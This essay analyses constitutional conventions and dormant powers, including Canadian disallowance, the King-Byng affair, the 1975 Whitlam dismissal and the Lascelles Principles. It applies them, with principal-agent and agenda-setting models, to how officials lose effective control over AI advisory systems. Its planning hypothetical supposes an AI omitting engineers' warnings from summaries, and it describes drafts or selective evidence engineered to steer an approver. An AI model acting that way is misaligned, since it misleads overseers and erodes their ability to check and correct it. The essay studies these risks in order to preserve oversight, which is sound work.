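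The parties must also be able to recognise a breach. In some other versions of the model, each side would rather cooperate but fears being the only one to do so. In others, both sides want a common rule but prefer different ones. In all of them, the convention lasts because of what people expect others to do, and it can fail when those expectations change. American presidents kept to two terms for nearly 150 years, until Franklin Roosevelt stood for a third in 1940 and won.

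On this account, a convention can survive when hardly anyone likes it, because each person complies to avoid being worse off by complaining alone. Vermeule points out that they also have nowhere to apply for a change, because no office made the rule. The constitutional lawyer Stanley de Smith, quoted in *The Conventions of the Constitution*, similarly described conventions as duties without adequate machinery for identifying, interpreting or changing them.

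For this reason, Vermeule thinks American courts should recognise conventions without enforcing them. His main example is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. A convention, rather than the statute, protected its commissioners from dismissal, and in a 2010 case the Supreme Court let the parties assume that protection. Vermeule predicted in 2013 that if a president dismissed a commissioner anyway, the Court would almost certainly reject a claim for back pay. The commissioners' independence would then depend only on how much political damage a president would suffer for dismissing them.

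### How an unused power can lapse

A convention can also cancel a power that the constitution still contains. Lawyers call this desuetude, the loss of a rule's or power's force through long disuse and open rejection. In the standard example, again Canadian, the constitution of 1867 lets the federal government disallow any provincial law within a year of receiving it. *Los métodos de la reforma informal* (Albert, 2019) counts 112 uses of this power, and *Original Powers* (Dalwood, 2024) lists 65 by 1896, another 31 by 1920 and 16 more by 1943. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019), the last law disallowed was an Alberta law against selling land to "enemy aliens" or Hutterites, a communal religious group. Five years earlier, the Supreme Court had unanimously held that the power was still valid.

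Albert argues that the power has since lapsed. In an earlier article that Dalwood quotes, Albert sets three conditions for constitutional desuetude: officials must have left the power unused for a long time, they must have done so consciously, and they must have publicly repudiated it. The second condition rules out powers that everyone has forgotten. The third separates desuetude from dormancy, Albert's term for the disuse of a power designed to be used rarely, such as the Australian governor-general's power to dismiss a government.

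He adds that officials now follow a new unwritten rule in place of the old one. When the Canadian government objects to a provincial law today, it can ask the Supreme Court for an opinion. By 1990, 84 per cent of such requests to the courts had involved disputes about federalism, the kind that disallowance once settled.

Nobody doubts that the disallowance power has long gone unused, but whether it has been repudiated is disputed. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Can the Federal Government Disallow Quebec's Anti-Religious Symbols Act* (2019) reports the argument that the power survives because no prime minister has ever declared it obsolete. Albert replies that a Senate committee called it exhausted in 1980. Dalwood argues that the politicians who rewrote the constitution in 1982 knowingly kept it. In 1971 Pierre Trudeau's government was willing to give up the power in exchange for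 a charter of rights that bound the provinces, but Trudeau withdrew the offer a decade later when the provinces insisted on a clause that would let them override some of those rights. Dalwood also denies that any written power can lapse, because later generations can always appeal to the text against the practice.

Dalwood has the better evidence on the narrower historical point. A Senate committee does not hold the power, and a government that thought the power worthless would have had little reason to withdraw an offer to abolish it. But keeping a power to bargain with does not show that anyone is ready to use it, and Dalwood acknowledges that most scholars consider it obsolete. Eighty years of disuse cannot settle whether the power has lapsed, because governments would have left the same record if they had only been saving it for an emergency.

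### A benefits agency after eight years

A hypothetical agency decides claims for disability benefit, and the law gives a caseworker authority over each decision. Eight years ago the agency installed an AI system that reads the medical evidence and recommends an award or a refusal. Caseworkers have approved 98% of its recommendations every year since.

In the first year, caseworkers approved the AI's recommendations because it was convenient: the recommendations mostly matched what they would have decided and saved an hour of reading. A caseworker who disagreed changed the result and typed a line of explanation, just as she did when she approved, and nobody remarked on the change.

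In the third year, the agency introduced a form for overriding the system's recommendation. The form requires two paragraphs of reasons and a manager's signature, whereas an approval now takes one click. In the fifth year, auditors found a batch of mistaken awards. A caseworker who had overridden the system to make one of them received a formal warning, while colleagues who had approved equally mistaken recommendations received no warning. In the sixth year, the agency added a statement to its training manual that claimants in the same circumstances should get the same answer whoever handles the file. By the eighth year, experienced staff tell newcomers that "we go with the recommendation", and those who depart from it begin their notes with an apology.

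An investigator who applied Jennings's first question would find hundreds of thousands of approvals, nearly all of them useless as precedents because the caseworker agreed with the system. The investigator should look for cases in which a caseworker thought the recommendation was wrong but followed it, just as the Canadian judges concentrated on the five amendments that affected provincial powers. Override forms that caseworkers started and abandoned would also help, as negative precedents. If there were 10 of these in the third year and 300 in the eighth, something has probably changed that the approval rate does not show. Some of those caseworkers may only have had second thoughts, so the investigator would still have to ask them why they stopped.

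Their answers bear on the second question because they can show whether officials follow the advice out of habit ("It's usually right") or because they feel bound by a rule ("I would have paid her, but we're supposed to follow it"). If Heard is correct, few people will say in an official record that they felt bound, so the investigator will need to rely on how the office reacts to overrides.

The form is fairly weak evidence that officials feel bound. They must explain an override but not an approval, but the agency may want the explanations in order to improve the software, and a tedious form would discourage overrides even among people who felt no duty to follow the recommendations. The warning is better evidence, because several people made the same mistake and only the one who had departed from the recommendation took the blame. That is enough to show a thin obligation, based on fear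 of sanctions. The apologies suggest a thicker one, since no regulation requires them, though a nervous employee might also apologise to avoid a warning.

The manual's reason for following the system affects whether colleagues can fairly criticize a caseworker who overrides it. If the only reason were to save time, nobody could reasonably criticize her for staying late to read a file herself. But when the reason is equal treatment, her override can look unfair to the next claimant with the same condition. Equal treatment would no longer be a reason to follow the system if it began to give different recommendations on identical evidence.

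By Jennings's test, the practice probably changed from a convenience to an obligation some time after the sixth year, when the precedents, the reason and the belief were all in place. Vermeule's thin obligation may have existed from the fifth year, once staff had heard about the warning. If Perry and Tucker are right, the agency's director could have created the rule immediately by announcing it, as long as staff accepted the director's authority to do so. Whenever the rule arose, a caseworker who now feels bound by it has lost effective control because the outcome no longer depends on her judgement, even though an override would still take effect.

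The power to override has not lapsed, because caseworkers still use it in 2 cases out of 100. If they stopped, we would apply Albert's conditions by looking at what the agency's leaders said about the power. A director would be repudiating it by telling the press that staff no longer second-guess the system, but could keep it available by reminding staff every year that they may override and praising a few who had, even if overrides stayed close to zero.

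### What the approval rate leaves out

The agency's approval rate stayed at 98 per cent when following the system changed from a convenience to a duty, so a high rate does not establish that officials feel bound. Similarly, the turkey and Electoral College practices are both extremely regular, but only one of them is a rule. A lower rate would not rule out a convention either. If everyone in the agency agreed that caseworkers should decide claims from terminally ill people themselves, the approval rate might be 85 per cent even though a strict convention governed all the other claims.

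Override rates are still useful for noticing change. If the agency abolished the form and the warnings in one office and overrides there tripled, the form and warnings had probably been deterring them. If the rate stayed the same, the staff might agree with the system or might have come to feel obliged to follow it. To tell which, the agency would have to find out what caseworkers thought of the recommendations and how they would regard a colleague who rejected one.

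### Whether software can be party to a convention

Under Marshall and Moodie's definition, the people who operate the constitution must regard a convention as binding. The recommendations of an AI system that only advises and drafts can therefore become the subject of a convention even if the system itself regards nothing as binding. Presidential electors have a duty to vote according to the election result, and they owe it to their party and its voters rather than to the vote count. Caseworkers could similarly come to owe each other, their managers and the claimants a duty to follow the system's recommendations.

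Such a convention would lack the exchange that supported binding royal advice, in which ministers gained control over decisions and took the blame for them. Jaconelli's idea of reciprocity does not fit either, because the system has no power to give up and cannot retaliate if a caseworker ignores it. Only people can impose sanctions, so the managers could weaken the convention by withdrawing the form, changing the manual and ending the warnings.

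But if officials feel bound to follow whatever the system recommends, what they have to do can change while the convention stays the same. Ministers' advice to the monarch also changed with each new government, but those changes followed elections or votes in Parliament. The agency's supplier can change the recommendations with a software update. If the new version is stricter about back pain, caseworkers who feel bound to follow it will refuse more of those claims, even if nobody at the agency has decided that they should.

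## What happens when a dormant power is used

The caseworkers at the benefits agency still override the system in 2% of cases, so they have some idea of what happens when they do. Heads of state may go decades without rejecting their ministers' advice. When one finally does, observers can see who obeys, who takes over the work and what becomes of the office, and so how much control still came with the legal power. Such episodes are rough natural experiments, since nobody arranged them as tests but they allow some comparison.

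### Canada, 1926

In June 1926 the Canadian prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King, wanted an election before the House of Commons could censure his government over corruption in the customs department. His Liberals had won fewer seats than the Conservatives the year before and governed with the support of a smaller party, the Progressives. The legal power to dissolve Parliament belonged to the governor general, Lord Byng, who represented the monarch in Canada.

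In *Unintended Consequences*, Harnish reconstructs the argument between King and Byng from King's diaries. King insisted that Byng had to accept his advice or take the consequences, and that a governor general was "not an umpire". Byng answered that they had agreed after the election to let the House decide who should govern, and that the Conservative leader, Arthur Meighen, deserved his chance. When King urged him to ask London for guidance, Byng pointed out that King had often said it was not for England to advise. On 28 June Byng refused to sign the order to dissolve Parliament. King resigned at once and declined to suggest a successor.

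Byng's refusal took effect because Meighen agreed that night to form a government. But at the time, members who took a paid ministerial post had to give up their seats and win them again. Meighen gave up his own seat and tried to save his colleagues' votes by naming them only as acting ministers. King's Liberals attacked these appointments as illegal. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, the new government survived four votes and lost the fifth. It lost by a single vote on its third day, after one Progressive apparently forgot an arrangement with an absent colleague that should have kept him from voting.

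Byng then granted Meighen the dissolution he had refused King, which gave King a grievance to campaign on. The Liberals won 116 seats to the Conservatives' 91, and Meighen lost both his seat and the party leadership. At an Imperial Conference that autumn, Britain and the self-governing dominions agreed that a governor general represented the Crown and was not an agent of the British government. The legal power to refuse a dissolution survived, but the Canadian Museum of History's *King−Byng affair* notes that no governor general has publicly refused a prime minister's advice since.

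The refusal may not have decided the election. Hyatt's *The King-Byng Episode* prints a letter in which Byng's friend Arthur Currie told him that the constitutional issue had "cut no ice" and blamed Meighen's tariff policy and his unpopularity in Quebec. Currie obviously wanted to console Byng, though Quebec's dislike of Meighen did go back to conscription in the First World War. Byng told Currie privately that he had been forced to choose between looking unconstitutional and being "a moral coward", but he never defended his decision in public.

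### Australia, 1975

In October 1975 the opposition parties in the Australian Senate held back supply, the money for the ordinary work of government. Their leader, Malcolm Fraser, demanded an election. The prime minister, Gough Whitlam, had a majority in the House of Representatives and refused to let the Senate decide who governed. On 11 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed him. *Letter to Gough Whitlam from Sir John Kerr* (1975) cites section 64 of the constitution, under which ministers hold office at the governor-general's pleasure. No governor-general had used that power against an elected prime minister before.

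Kerr published his reasons the same day, in a statement now held by the National Archives of Australia. He argued that a prime minister who cannot obtain supply must either resign or advise an election, and that the governor-general has a duty to remove one who will do neither. Voters would then decide the dispute.

Kerr had prepared carefully. Madden and Laing, in *The dismissal*, record that the day before he dismissed Whitlam, the chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, formally confirmed his right to act. On the morning of the dismissal, Kerr spoke to Fraser by telephone. The University of Melbourne's *A momentous phone call* describes the note that Fraser made at 9.55 on the back of a meeting agenda, listing Kerr's conditions for dismissing Whitlam. Fraser would serve as caretaker until an election for both houses, make no major policy changes and get supply through the Senate.

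The outcome that afternoon depended on who knew what, and when. The Speaker of the House, Gordon Scholes, set out the times in a letter to the Queen, also in the National Archives of Australia. The Senate had passed supply by 2.25, with Labor senators unaware that their government had fallen. Fraser told the House at 2.35 that he was prime minister. At 3.15 the House voted 64 to 54 that it had no confidence in him and asked for Whitlam's return. Scholes immediately sought a meeting with Kerr and got an appointment for 4.45, but Kerr dissolved Parliament at 4.30. Pearls and Irritations' *The Second Dismissal*, a hostile account, says that Whitlam's side had expected Kerr to act on the House's vote. If the Labor senators had known of the dismissal at two o'clock, as they did by three, they could at least have tried to delay supply, the main thing Fraser had to offer.

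The public service obeyed the new prime minister. John Menadue, whom Whitlam had personally chosen to head the prime minister's department, recalls in *Working with PM Fraser* that he did not consider resigning "for one moment". His department prepared briefings for whichever side won the December election. The Queen declined to intervene. Fraser's coalition won the election with a 55-seat majority.

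Kerr resigned in 1977 with a damaged reputation. A referendum that year required vacant Senate seats to go to a member of the departing senator's party, because state governments had filled two Labor vacancies with non-Labor senators before the crisis. It did not change the Senate's power over supply or the governor-general's power of dismissal.

### Two monarchs who would not sign

In 1990 the Belgian parliament passed a bill allowing abortion in some circumstances. It needed the King's signature, and King Baudouin, a devout Catholic, told the prime minister that he could not give it. He asked whether freedom of conscience applied to everyone except the King, and he asked the government to find a solution that would not obstruct parliament.

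The ministers used a constitutional clause intended for a king who was unable to reign. They declared Baudouin unable to reign, took over his powers and signed the bill themselves. Parliament restored him within two days. He had kept his name off the law without delaying it much, and he still had the legal power to withhold his signature.

The Belgian constitution also makes every act of the King invalid unless a minister signs it too. That prevents a king from acting alone, but it gives ministers no way to make him sign, so they had to treat a healthy man as incapable. Blackburn has suggested that a British monarch with a conscientious objection could similarly step aside for a short regency under the Regency Act of 1937, which covers a monarch who is unavailable "for some definite cause".

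Luxembourg permanently removed its monarch's power to block legislation after he said he would use it. The constitution said that the Grand Duke "sanctions and promulgates" the laws, so a bill needed his approval to become law. In December 2008, Grand Duke Henri announced that he would not sign a bill to legalise euthanasia. The prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, also opposed the bill but thought that parliament's decision had to prevail. He proposed deleting the reference to sanctioning, and Henri agreed. Parliament amended the constitution in March 2009 so that laws no longer needed the Grand Duke's approval, and Henri promulgated the euthanasia law a few days later.

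### Electors who broke their pledges

American presidential electors have a legal vote and a firm duty to cast it for their party's candidate. After the 2016 election, some Democratic electors hoped to deny Donald Trump a majority by persuading Republican electors to support a different Republican. They needed 37 to defect, but only two did, and those two voted for different people.

Three electors in Washington State had pledged to vote for Hillary Clinton but voted for Colin Powell, a Republican former secretary of state. The state counted their votes and fined each of them $1,000. When an elector in Colorado tried to vote for John Kasich, the Republican governor of Ohio, officials discarded his ballot and appointed a substitute, who voted for Clinton.

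In *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a state may punish electors who break their pledges, and it upheld Colorado's action on the same day. The Constitution does not mention pledges. The Court relied on the states' power to appoint electors and on more than two centuries of practice. Out of more than 23,000 electoral votes, it counted about 180 cast against a pledge, a third of them in 1872, when a defeated candidate died before the electors met. None had changed the result of a presidential election. The ruling allowed states to restrict the power but did not abolish it, and electors can still break their pledges in states that do not penalise or replace them.

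### What made refusals hold

Two other governments formed after a refused dissolution lasted longer than the one Byng appointed. In September 1939 South Africa's prime minister, J. B. M. Hertzog, wanted to stay out of the war with Germany, lost the vote in parliament and asked for an election. The governor-general, Sir Patrick Duncan, refused. Jan Smuts, who had led the majority against Hertzog, formed a government and remained in power until 1948. In 2017, 51 days after an election, the premier of British Columbia, Christy Clark, asked for another. The province's lieutenant governor, Judith Guichon, refused and appointed John Horgan, whose party had already signed an agreement with the Greens. Horgan governed for more than three years before he called an election.

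Smuts and Horgan each had a majority ready. Meighen could only hope that the Progressives would hold together. Fraser had no majority in the House, but he only had to obtain supply and call an election, and he could do both in an afternoon. Baudouin and Henri had no alternative government to turn to, because the parliaments that had passed the bills would not have supported one that wanted to stop them.

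The cases also differ in who carried out the decision. Australian officials accepted Kerr's choice of prime minister, and Belgian officials accepted a law signed by ministers in place of the King. In Colorado, the officials who collected the ballots refused to count one. Each outcome depended on what the officials handling the papers accepted as valid. The holder of the power also has to know in time what others are doing, as Kerr did and the Labor senators did not.

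Whether the public accepts the reason for using a power seems to matter more for the office than for the immediate result. Kerr could say he was letting the voters decide, and they supported the man he had appointed, but many Australians still thought he had ambushed an elected government. Byng believed he had a good reason but kept silent about it, so King could tell the story his own way. Baudouin and Henri objected on grounds of personal conscience. People could respect that without agreeing that one man's conscience should settle the law for everyone else, and each country found a way to honour the objection and pass the bill.

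These cases are too few to show how often a refusal succeeds, and they are famous because the adviser persisted and the conflict became public. If a minister quietly withdraws a proposal after the palace signals disapproval, there is no crisis to study. The causes are also hard to separate, since a majority, a persuasive argument and the outbreak of war all favoured Smuts. Elections are a poor measure too, because Australians in 1975 were voting on the economy as well as on Kerr. The safest inference is that none of these refusals produced a lasting change of course without somebody else who was able and willing to govern. In Belgium and Luxembourg, the lack of an alternative was enough to defeat the refusal, even though nobody disputed the legal power.

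### The Lascelles Principles

After the British election of 1950 left the Labour government with a tiny majority, people began to ask whether George VI could refuse the prime minister another election. The King's private secretary, Sir Alan Lascelles, answered in a letter to *The Times*, which he signed "Senex". A prime minister could ask for a dissolution, he wrote, but could not demand one. No wise monarch would refuse unless satisfied on three points:

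1. the Parliament already sitting could still do useful work;
2. an election would harm the national economy;
3. the monarch could rely on finding another prime minister able to govern for a reasonable period with a majority in the Commons.

The Lascelles Principles, as people now call them, restrict the monarch more than the prime minister. Under them, a refusal is unwise unless all three conditions hold, but the monarch does not have to refuse when they do. Lascelles tested the principles on two precedents. He thought Duncan's refusal in 1939 had satisfied all three conditions, while Byng's had appeared to, but the third had "proved illusory".

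The Canadian case shows the weakness of the list, because the third condition requires the monarch to make a forecast before anyone has tried to govern. A head of state can consult party leaders and count seats. Byng could have done so more thoroughly, but he could not have learned that way that a member would forget his voting arrangement. The second condition is weaker still, since almost any election could be said to unsettle the economy. The historian Peter Hennessy reported in 1994 that officials had dropped it from their internal guidance.

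The principles did not apply between 2011 and 2022, because a statute had replaced the monarch's power to dissolve Parliament. Parliament restored the power in 2022, and the principles are generally thought to have revived with it. But not everyone accepts them, and a rule that exists in a pseudonymous letter and officials' guidance binds only as far as prime ministers and monarchs accept it.

### Whether the monarch may still refuse

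Blackburn thinks the monarch has no personal discretion over royal assent, dissolution or the choice of a prime minister. The parties settle who leads them, the prime minister decides when to ask for an election, and the monarch performs the legal act. He points out that Elizabeth II granted early elections in 1966 and 1974 as a matter of course.

Blackburn allows one exception. If a prime minister lost a general election and asked for a second one to avoid leaving office, the monarch would have to refuse, dismiss the prime minister and appoint the leader of the opposition. Blackburn calls this a duty, not a matter of discretion, because no other legal mechanism could stop the request. Yet somebody has to judge that the prime minister has lost the authority to govern. Blackburn says the palace should wait for the House of Commons to ask for the dismissal, or invite it to do so. This is a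 sensible way to keep the judgement with elected people, provided that the Commons can meet.

In August 2019, Boris Johnson's government advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament for about five weeks, shortly before Britain was due to leave the European Union. Prorogation ends a session of Parliament and stops all its business until the next session begins. The Queen agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the advice was unlawful because it prevented Parliament from doing its work and had no reasonable justification. The Court did not decide whether the Queen had been obliged to follow the advice.

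Theil, in *Unconstitutional Prorogation of Parliament*, argues that the Queen was not bound to accept her ministers' advice to prorogue Parliament. Ministers' advice binds the monarch because ministers answer to Parliament, and a government that sends Parliament away removes that reason. He would allow a refusal when the government has lost the confidence of the Commons, or when it wants to escape scrutiny or stop Parliament from passing a bill. The monarch could also agree on condition that Parliament voted for the prorogation, or refer a doubtful request to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a court that can give the Crown legal advice.

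Members of Parliament could try to defend themselves by voting the government out first, but Theil argues that nothing guarantees them enough time. For example, in 2008 Stephen Harper's minority government in Canada faced near-certain defeat and asked for a prorogation. The governor general granted it after a few hours' deliberation. During the six-week break, the main opposition party changed its leader, and the new leader dropped the plan to remove Harper.

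Earlier in 2019, constitutional lawyers had argued about an odder use of a dormant power. Parliament passed a Brexit bill that the government opposed, and some people asked whether ministers could advise the Queen to refuse assent. Blackburn thinks that she would have had to comply. Adam Tomkins and Rodney Brazier had taken a similar view in earlier work, partly because Parliament could punish the ministers afterwards. Mark Elliott replied that this would give the prime minister a veto over a sovereign Parliament. Jeff King argued that the monarch gives assent as part of Parliament, so ministers have no role in advising on it. Nick Barber thought that a convention meant to protect democracy could not require the monarch to frustrate it. The government let the bill through, so the question was not tested.

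That argument was about whether advisers could use the monarch's veto for their own ends. Even a power its holder would never use alone is valuable to anyone who can direct the holder, so the veto can still do harm under a rule that the monarch always follows advice.

Theil has the better case where a government has lost the confidence of the Commons, because the usual reason for following ministers' advice has gone. His other two situations would require the monarch to judge ministers' motives, and a monarch who misjudged them would have no electoral mandate to rely on. But his proposal has a practical advantage over Byng's and Kerr's decisions, because refusing a prorogation does not immediately require a new government. Parliament goes on sitting, and the worst result, he writes, is that it remains ready to legislate and scrutinise.

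### Refusing an AI system's advice

The planning minister's position also depends on what happens after she refuses. If she rejects one draft approval and the existing rules keep the site as it is until she decides, she resembles a monarch who refuses a prorogation, because nobody has to do anything new for the refusal to hold. If the law approves the houses automatically after a deadline, she resembles Byng and needs a replacement decision before the deadline.

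Suppose the minister discovers that the system has been leaving engineers' warnings out of its summaries, and orders the department to stop using it. Forty appeals arrive each week. If each takes a planner a full day, the department needs eight planners. With only two, it would decide ten appeals a week and fall thirty further behind every week. The minister has the right to stop the system, and her officials may obey her at once, but within a month or two she will probably have to bring the system back. Rejecting three drafts in an ordinary week would not have warned her of this, because two planners can rewrite three letters. She would learn more by having the department handle a whole week's appeals without the system.

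She would also need to know who can carry out the order. Menadue and his colleagues served whoever held the legal office, and her own civil servants would probably do the same. But if the supplier's technicians control the software that sends the letters, they may wait for their own manager or ask whether the contract allows a suspension, while letters continue to go out. The contract could name the person whose instruction they must follow, and the department could check that the instruction works. She would need to hear about the missing warnings before the letters were issued, which is unlikely if her only regular report comes from the same system.

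Managers can bypass a human refusal in ways that closely resemble the Belgian and Luxembourg solutions. At the benefits agency, they could pass a disputed claim to another caseworker who will approve the recommendation. That may be reasonable when the first caseworker has a religious objection to a kind of award. It is much harder to defend when she thinks the system has misread the medical evidence, because her objection is then about whether the decision is correct. Managers could also rewrite her job description so that she "issues" decisions instead of "approving" them. She would then lose the right to refuse, although a human name would still appear on every letter.

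An agency could write its own version of the Lascelles Principles, stating in advance when staff may suspend the system. The rule might, for example, allow a suspension when a sample of files shows that the summaries omit important evidence. A caseworker who suspended the system could then point to an accepted reason and would be less exposed to criticism than Byng was. The agency would still have to predict whether anyone else could do the work for long enough, which Byng misjudged, but unlike him it could test the replacement before needing it.

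## Who decides when the adviser knows more: two models

A department could keep enough planners to handle a full week of appeals without its AI system, but the better the system's drafts are, the harder it is to justify paying those planners. A minister may therefore have good reason to stop checking the drafts. Two economic models help show how much control she gives up. In the first, the adviser's power comes from knowing more than she does. In the second, she knows as much as the adviser, whose power comes from writing the only proposal.

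### How a principal can lose control and gain by it

Aghion and Tirole model a principal, who has formal authority, and a subordinate who advises her. They face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. One is best for the principal, one is best for the adviser, and some are so bad that neither would pick one at random. The principal learns the value of every project with probability E, and the adviser with probability e.

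If the principal learns the projects' values, she picks her favourite, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser learns them, she accepts the adviser's favourite, because on average it gives her a share α of her best possible payoff, and rejecting it would give her nothing. If neither learns them, no project goes ahead. The adviser therefore decides with probability (1−E)e, where E is the probability that the principal learns the values and e is the probability that the adviser does.

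Learning takes effort. Aghion and Tirole leave its cost general, but a simple version sets the best payoff at 1, the cost of effort at E²/2, and e at a fixed value. The principal's net payoff is then

E + (1−E)αe − E²/2.

Relying on the adviser would give her αe on average, so checking slightly more gains her 1−αe per unit of E, while the added effort reduces her payoff by E per unit. She does best where the two are equal, at E = 1−αe, so she checks less when the adviser is better informed (higher e) or has aims closer to her own (higher α).

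Suppose α is 0.9. If the adviser learns the values half the time, the principal learns them with probability 0.55, and the adviser decides about 23% of cases. If the adviser learns them 95% of the time instead, the principal cuts her own probability to 0.145, and the adviser decides 81% of cases. The principal then decides about a quarter as often as before, but her net payoff rises by over 40%, from about 0.60 to 0.87.

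A minister in this position could truthfully say that she was happy with the system and had been right to stop reading most of the files. We can learn something about her payoff from her satisfaction, but not who makes the decisions.

In the same model, overload makes the minister less likely to understand any given file. If she has forty identical files and the strain on her depends on her total effort, she has to divide her attention among them. With the weaker adviser, she would have a 55% chance of understanding a file if it were her only one, but only about a 1.4% chance of understanding each of the forty. Aghion and Tirole find that deadlines have a similar effect, making a principal more likely to rubber-stamp a decision when it is urgent.

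An official may accept advice even when she knows she could do better. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI recommendation or work out the answer herself. If she would be right 90% of the time and the system 85%, and a right answer is worth £100 more to her than a wrong one, working it out gains her £5 on average. She will therefore accept the recommendation if avoiding the effort is worth £6 to her.

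The minister's net payoff counts the effort she saves, which matters much less to the people affected by her decisions. In the simple version above, a minister without an adviser would investigate until she was certain and always choose the best project, for a net payoff of 0.5. With the weaker adviser, her net payoff rises to 0.60 but her decisions get worse, with an average value of only 0.75 before subtracting her effort. The example exaggerates this decline because real ministers cannot become certain with so little effort.

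Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that honest and informative AI advice can make decisions worse in this way. In their example, a treatment greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps low-risk patients and harms a third group. A doctor without AI advice would order tests before choosing. The advice can make her confident enough to skip the tests, even though they would have given her valuable information. They also show that, under a broad class of costs for gathering information, this cannot happen when there are only two possible conditions. A planning appeal usually raises more than two possibilities, so the minister does not have that guarantee.

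### When the adviser's aims change

The minister's decision to check less was sensible because α was 0.9. A software update or new criteria from the contractor could lower α without making the drafts look any less competent. If α falls to 0.3 and she does not notice, she will go on checking as little as before, and her payoff will drop to 0.38, which is less than the 0.5 she could have earned with no adviser.

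If she notices that the advice has become worse, she should investigate much more, which would bring her payoff back up to 0.54. But she may no longer have the staff to do it. If the department has let its planners go, making any given level of checking four times as costly, she will raise E only to about 0.18.

| Situation | α | Principal learns (E) | Adviser decides | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
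| Adviser learns half the time | 0.9 | 0.55 | 23% | 0.60 |
| Adviser learns 95% of the time | 0.9 | 0.145 | 81% | 0.87 |
| Aims diverge and she does not notice | 0.3 | 0.145 | 81% | 0.38 |
| She notices and still has her planners | 0.3 | 0.715 | 27% | 0.54 |
| She notices after the planners have gone | 0.3 | 0.18 | 78% | 0.35 |

A little checking may be enough to reveal a large change. If E is 0.145, she learns the facts of about six of the forty appeals each week. In a special case of the model, α is the probability that the same option is best for both parties. With α at 0.9, she would expect to disagree with the recommendation in about one of those files every two weeks. If α fell to 0.3, she would expect to disagree in about four a week. A fall to 0.8 would raise the number only to about one a week, which she could easily put down to chance. She might also miss a change that affected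 only sites on flood plains, unless she happened to check one of those files.

A minister who has not learned the facts herself can still use her right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the plausible projects would harm the principal, she can withhold approval until the adviser proves that the recommendation is not that project. The minister could, for example, refuse to sign any approval without the engineers' original flood report. This works only if she can easily verify the evidence, and it protects her from the worst option but does not ensure that she gets the best one.

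### The power of the only draft

In the second model, the approver knows what every option would mean for her. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) study public agencies that ask voters to approve a budget. The voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect. The agency knows what the voters want and seeks the largest budget they will accept. Cameron and McCarty (2004) say this kind of bargaining also occurs when a subordinate offers a superior an alternative to current policy.

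Suppose a site already has permission for 20 houses and a developer has appealed for more. The minister thinks 50 would be right, and the further a number is from 50 in either direction, the less she likes it. The contractor has configured the system to recommend as many houses as she will accept. If she rejects the draft, the site keeps its permission for 20, which is 30 away from her ideal. A draft for 80 is also 30 away, so 80 is the most she will accept. If the existing permission were for 45 houses, she would accept no more than 55.

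If the fallback is below 50 houses, the most the minister will accept is 100 minus the fallback. A poor fallback gives the drafter power because the minister will accept worse proposals rather than refuse. With a fallback of 20, she will accept as many as 80 houses, but she gains nothing at 80 because she likes it no better than 20.

She still had some influence on the result. If she came to think that 45 houses would be right, the highest number she would accept would fall from 80 to 70. She has formed her own view and her refusal would take effect, but her judgement only limits what the drafter can propose.

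If she had the right to amend the draft, she would change 80 to 50 and sign, whether the fallback was 20 or 45. That right would be of little use if nobody could rewrite the permission's conditions before the deadline, so its value depends on how the department prepares its drafts.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect of the fallback with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive the new one can be and still win a majority. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a design so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. They also proposed testing their model on Oregon school districts, where the budget a district could adopt without a vote depended on its spending in 1916. The model predicts that districts where this budget was low should spend more, other things being equal.

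Members of Congress wanted zero-base budgeting, which would require agencies to periodically justify their whole budget from nothing, to control spending. Romer and Rosenthal replied that it might increase the power of agencies whose work a majority would never allow to stop, because voting no would then mean having no programme at all.

Requiring a human signature before any AI recommendation takes effect could still give the signer little control if rejecting a recommendation leaves something worse in place. If a disabled claimant gets nothing until a caseworker approves an award, the caseworker has a strong reason to approve a draft she thinks is too low. If the agency pays a reasonable temporary amount in the meantime, she can send the draft back without leaving the claimant with nothing. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the drafter cannot change the fallback, meaning what happens if the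 draft is rejected, but a department makes its own fallback worse when it dismisses the people who could write another draft.

An approver can benefit when the proposer is unsure what she wants. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), a proposer who does not know her preferred outcome may do best to offer her a menu of options, and she often gets her first choice. An AI system with a record of all her past decisions could predict what she will accept, so it would have less need to offer a menu.

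A drafter who also controls the evidence can combine the two sources of power. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) finds that a proposer gains from revealing part of the information when his aims and the approver's are likely to be far enough apart. In the planning example, a selective report on the housing shortage might persuade the minister that 60 houses would be right. With a fallback of 20, she would then accept 100, so raising her ideal by 10 houses gains the drafter 20.

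A committee can be easier to exploit than a single minister. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves that someone who can tailor each new proposal to the current default can gain dictatorial power over a group, under conditions that the paper describes as widely satisfied. Suppose three divisions have £30 million each, and head office can make any change that two of them approve. Head office first offers A and B £35 million each and C nothing, and keeps the remaining £20 million. It then offers A £36 million, B nothing and C £1 million. Finally, it offers A nothing, B £1 million and C £2 million. Each proposal passes because two divisions gain from it, and head office ends up with £87 million of the £90 million. The example assumes that the divisions consider only the current vote. A single approver could not lose money this way, because she would accept only changes that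 left her no worse off.

### Whether the human or the AI should decide

Aghion and Tirole give principals another reason not to check too much: a subordinate works less hard if he expects his principal to overrule him. They even argue that a firm should overload its managers somewhat, so that subordinates can count on being left alone. An AI system's performance does not suffer in this way when officials overrule it, but the human official who works beside it may make less effort.

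*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to this problem. A principal gives the final decision to either a human official or an AI system. The AI identifies the principal's best option with a known probability, and the official decides how much effort to put in. She puts in more effort when she has the final decision. Under either arrangement, she puts in less as the AI improves, and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

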